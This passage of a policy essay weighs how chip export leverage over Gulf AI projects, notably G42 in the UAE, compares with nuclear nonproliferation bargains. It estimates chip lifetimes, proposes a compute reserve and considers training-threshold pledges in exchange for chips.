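Ending chip sales does not disable the chips already delivered. Suppose G42 put its 35,000 Blackwell chips in one cluster and each chip did the work of about 2.5 H100s. The cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. If Washington then stopped all sales and 5 percent of the chips failed each year, about three-quarters would still work after five years. By then, the cluster could have completed nearly fifty such runs.

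The owner would still fall behind because, as the Middle East Institute notes, newer hardware soon overtakes any chip. If the largest data centers keep doubling in capacity every seven months, they will have about eleven times their current capacity in two years. A cutoff is therefore a much stronger threat to a government that wants to stay near the frontier than to one content with what it already has.

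Who owns and runs the chips matters more than where they are. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that the Gulf projects differ greatly in how much operational control American companies keep. Washington can order an American operator to cut off a customer in Abu Dhabi. If G42 owns the servers, Washington can only request a shutoff, unless the chips need a license that expires. Such licenses are so far only a proposal.

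Buyers also have a nuclear precedent for doubting that American supply will last. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for two reactors at Tarapur in India. It stopped after Congress passed a law in 1978 requiring buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. France took over the supply in 1982, which kept the reactors running, but India had learned not to rely on American promises. Foreign customers probably drew a similar lesson from the June order to Anthropic.

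A compute reserve modeled on the fuel bank could make rented access more credible. LMSYS's test suggests that 128 H200s can answer ten questions a day each for nearly a million people. Serving 100 million people would take about 13,000 chips, or roughly $400 million at $31,000 each, which is less than three times what the fuel bank cost. The reserve would have to replace its chips every few years, whereas stored uranium lasts, and it would be far too small to run large numbers of AI agents. But unlike a uranium store, it could rent out its chips in normal times.

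| Bargain | What the recipient gives | What the supplier gives | Who checks | How the supplier can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Nuclear weapons | Civilian technology, a promise of disarmament talks | IAEA | Stop fuel and equipment, seek sanctions |
| US–UAE reactor agreement, 2009 | Enrichment and reprocessing | Reactor technology and fuel | IAEA and Washington | Stop fuel, demand goods back |
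| AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Security measures and reports | Chips above the cap | BIS | Refuse further chips |
| UAE chip status, 2026 | Investment, American ownership of G42 | Chips without licenses | BIS | Remove buyers from the list |
| Chips for Peace | Regulation of advanced AI | A share of the benefits | Members | Withhold chips and services |
| NPT+ | The most advanced AI | Limits on its own use of AI | No proven method for norms on use | Withhold chips |

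### What a state would have to give up

Most states lost little by forgoing nuclear weapons, because few had a use for them and many had a powerful ally. No government would give up a general-purpose technology like AI on those terms, so a workable bargain would have to cover something narrower than AI as a whole.

The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium suggests what restraint a state might offer in exchange for compute. The country wanted electricity, and it could have reactors without making their fuel. A state can likewise use AI without training the largest models, so it could promise not to run training above a set threshold unless inspectors were present. This comes fairly close to the promise not to enrich, although Klyman and Piliero think AI has no equivalent. But the threshold would need constant revision, and the promise would not stop anyone from misusing a published model.

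Most governments might lose little by making such a promise. Just Security reports that Gulf companies have been shifting from frontier models toward applications of existing technology, and that Saudi officials were already stressing applications before the war with Iran. But Gulf governments originally wanted the chips so that their companies could train their own frontier models. A government might also refuse on principle to give up an option that American and Chinese companies keep.

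Gulf governments also hoped that buying American AI would help secure Washington's support for their defense, much as the American nuclear guarantee reassured allies that gave up the bomb. But Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March. Chips are a poor substitute for an alliance, so a state that agrees to restraint in return for chips will probably want a security promise too.

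The two leading AI powers are a harder case, since neither needs the other's permission to train a model. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like.

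Nobody has really tested trading compute for restraint with smaller states. In 2009 Washington made a ban on enrichment part of its reactor deal with the UAE, which accepted it. In 2026 Washington gave the UAE easier access to chips without visibly asking for any limit on training. American officials feared losing sales to Huawei, and a seller worried about competitors will not ask for much in return. Nuclear exporters had the same problem in the 1970s, until they agreed on common terms.

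The November rule gives Washington another chance to bargain, because chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licenses. Ang reports that Indonesia is asking its companies how the rule will affect investment in data centers. The United States could offer those five governments the UAE's license-free status in return for inspections and notice of large training runs.
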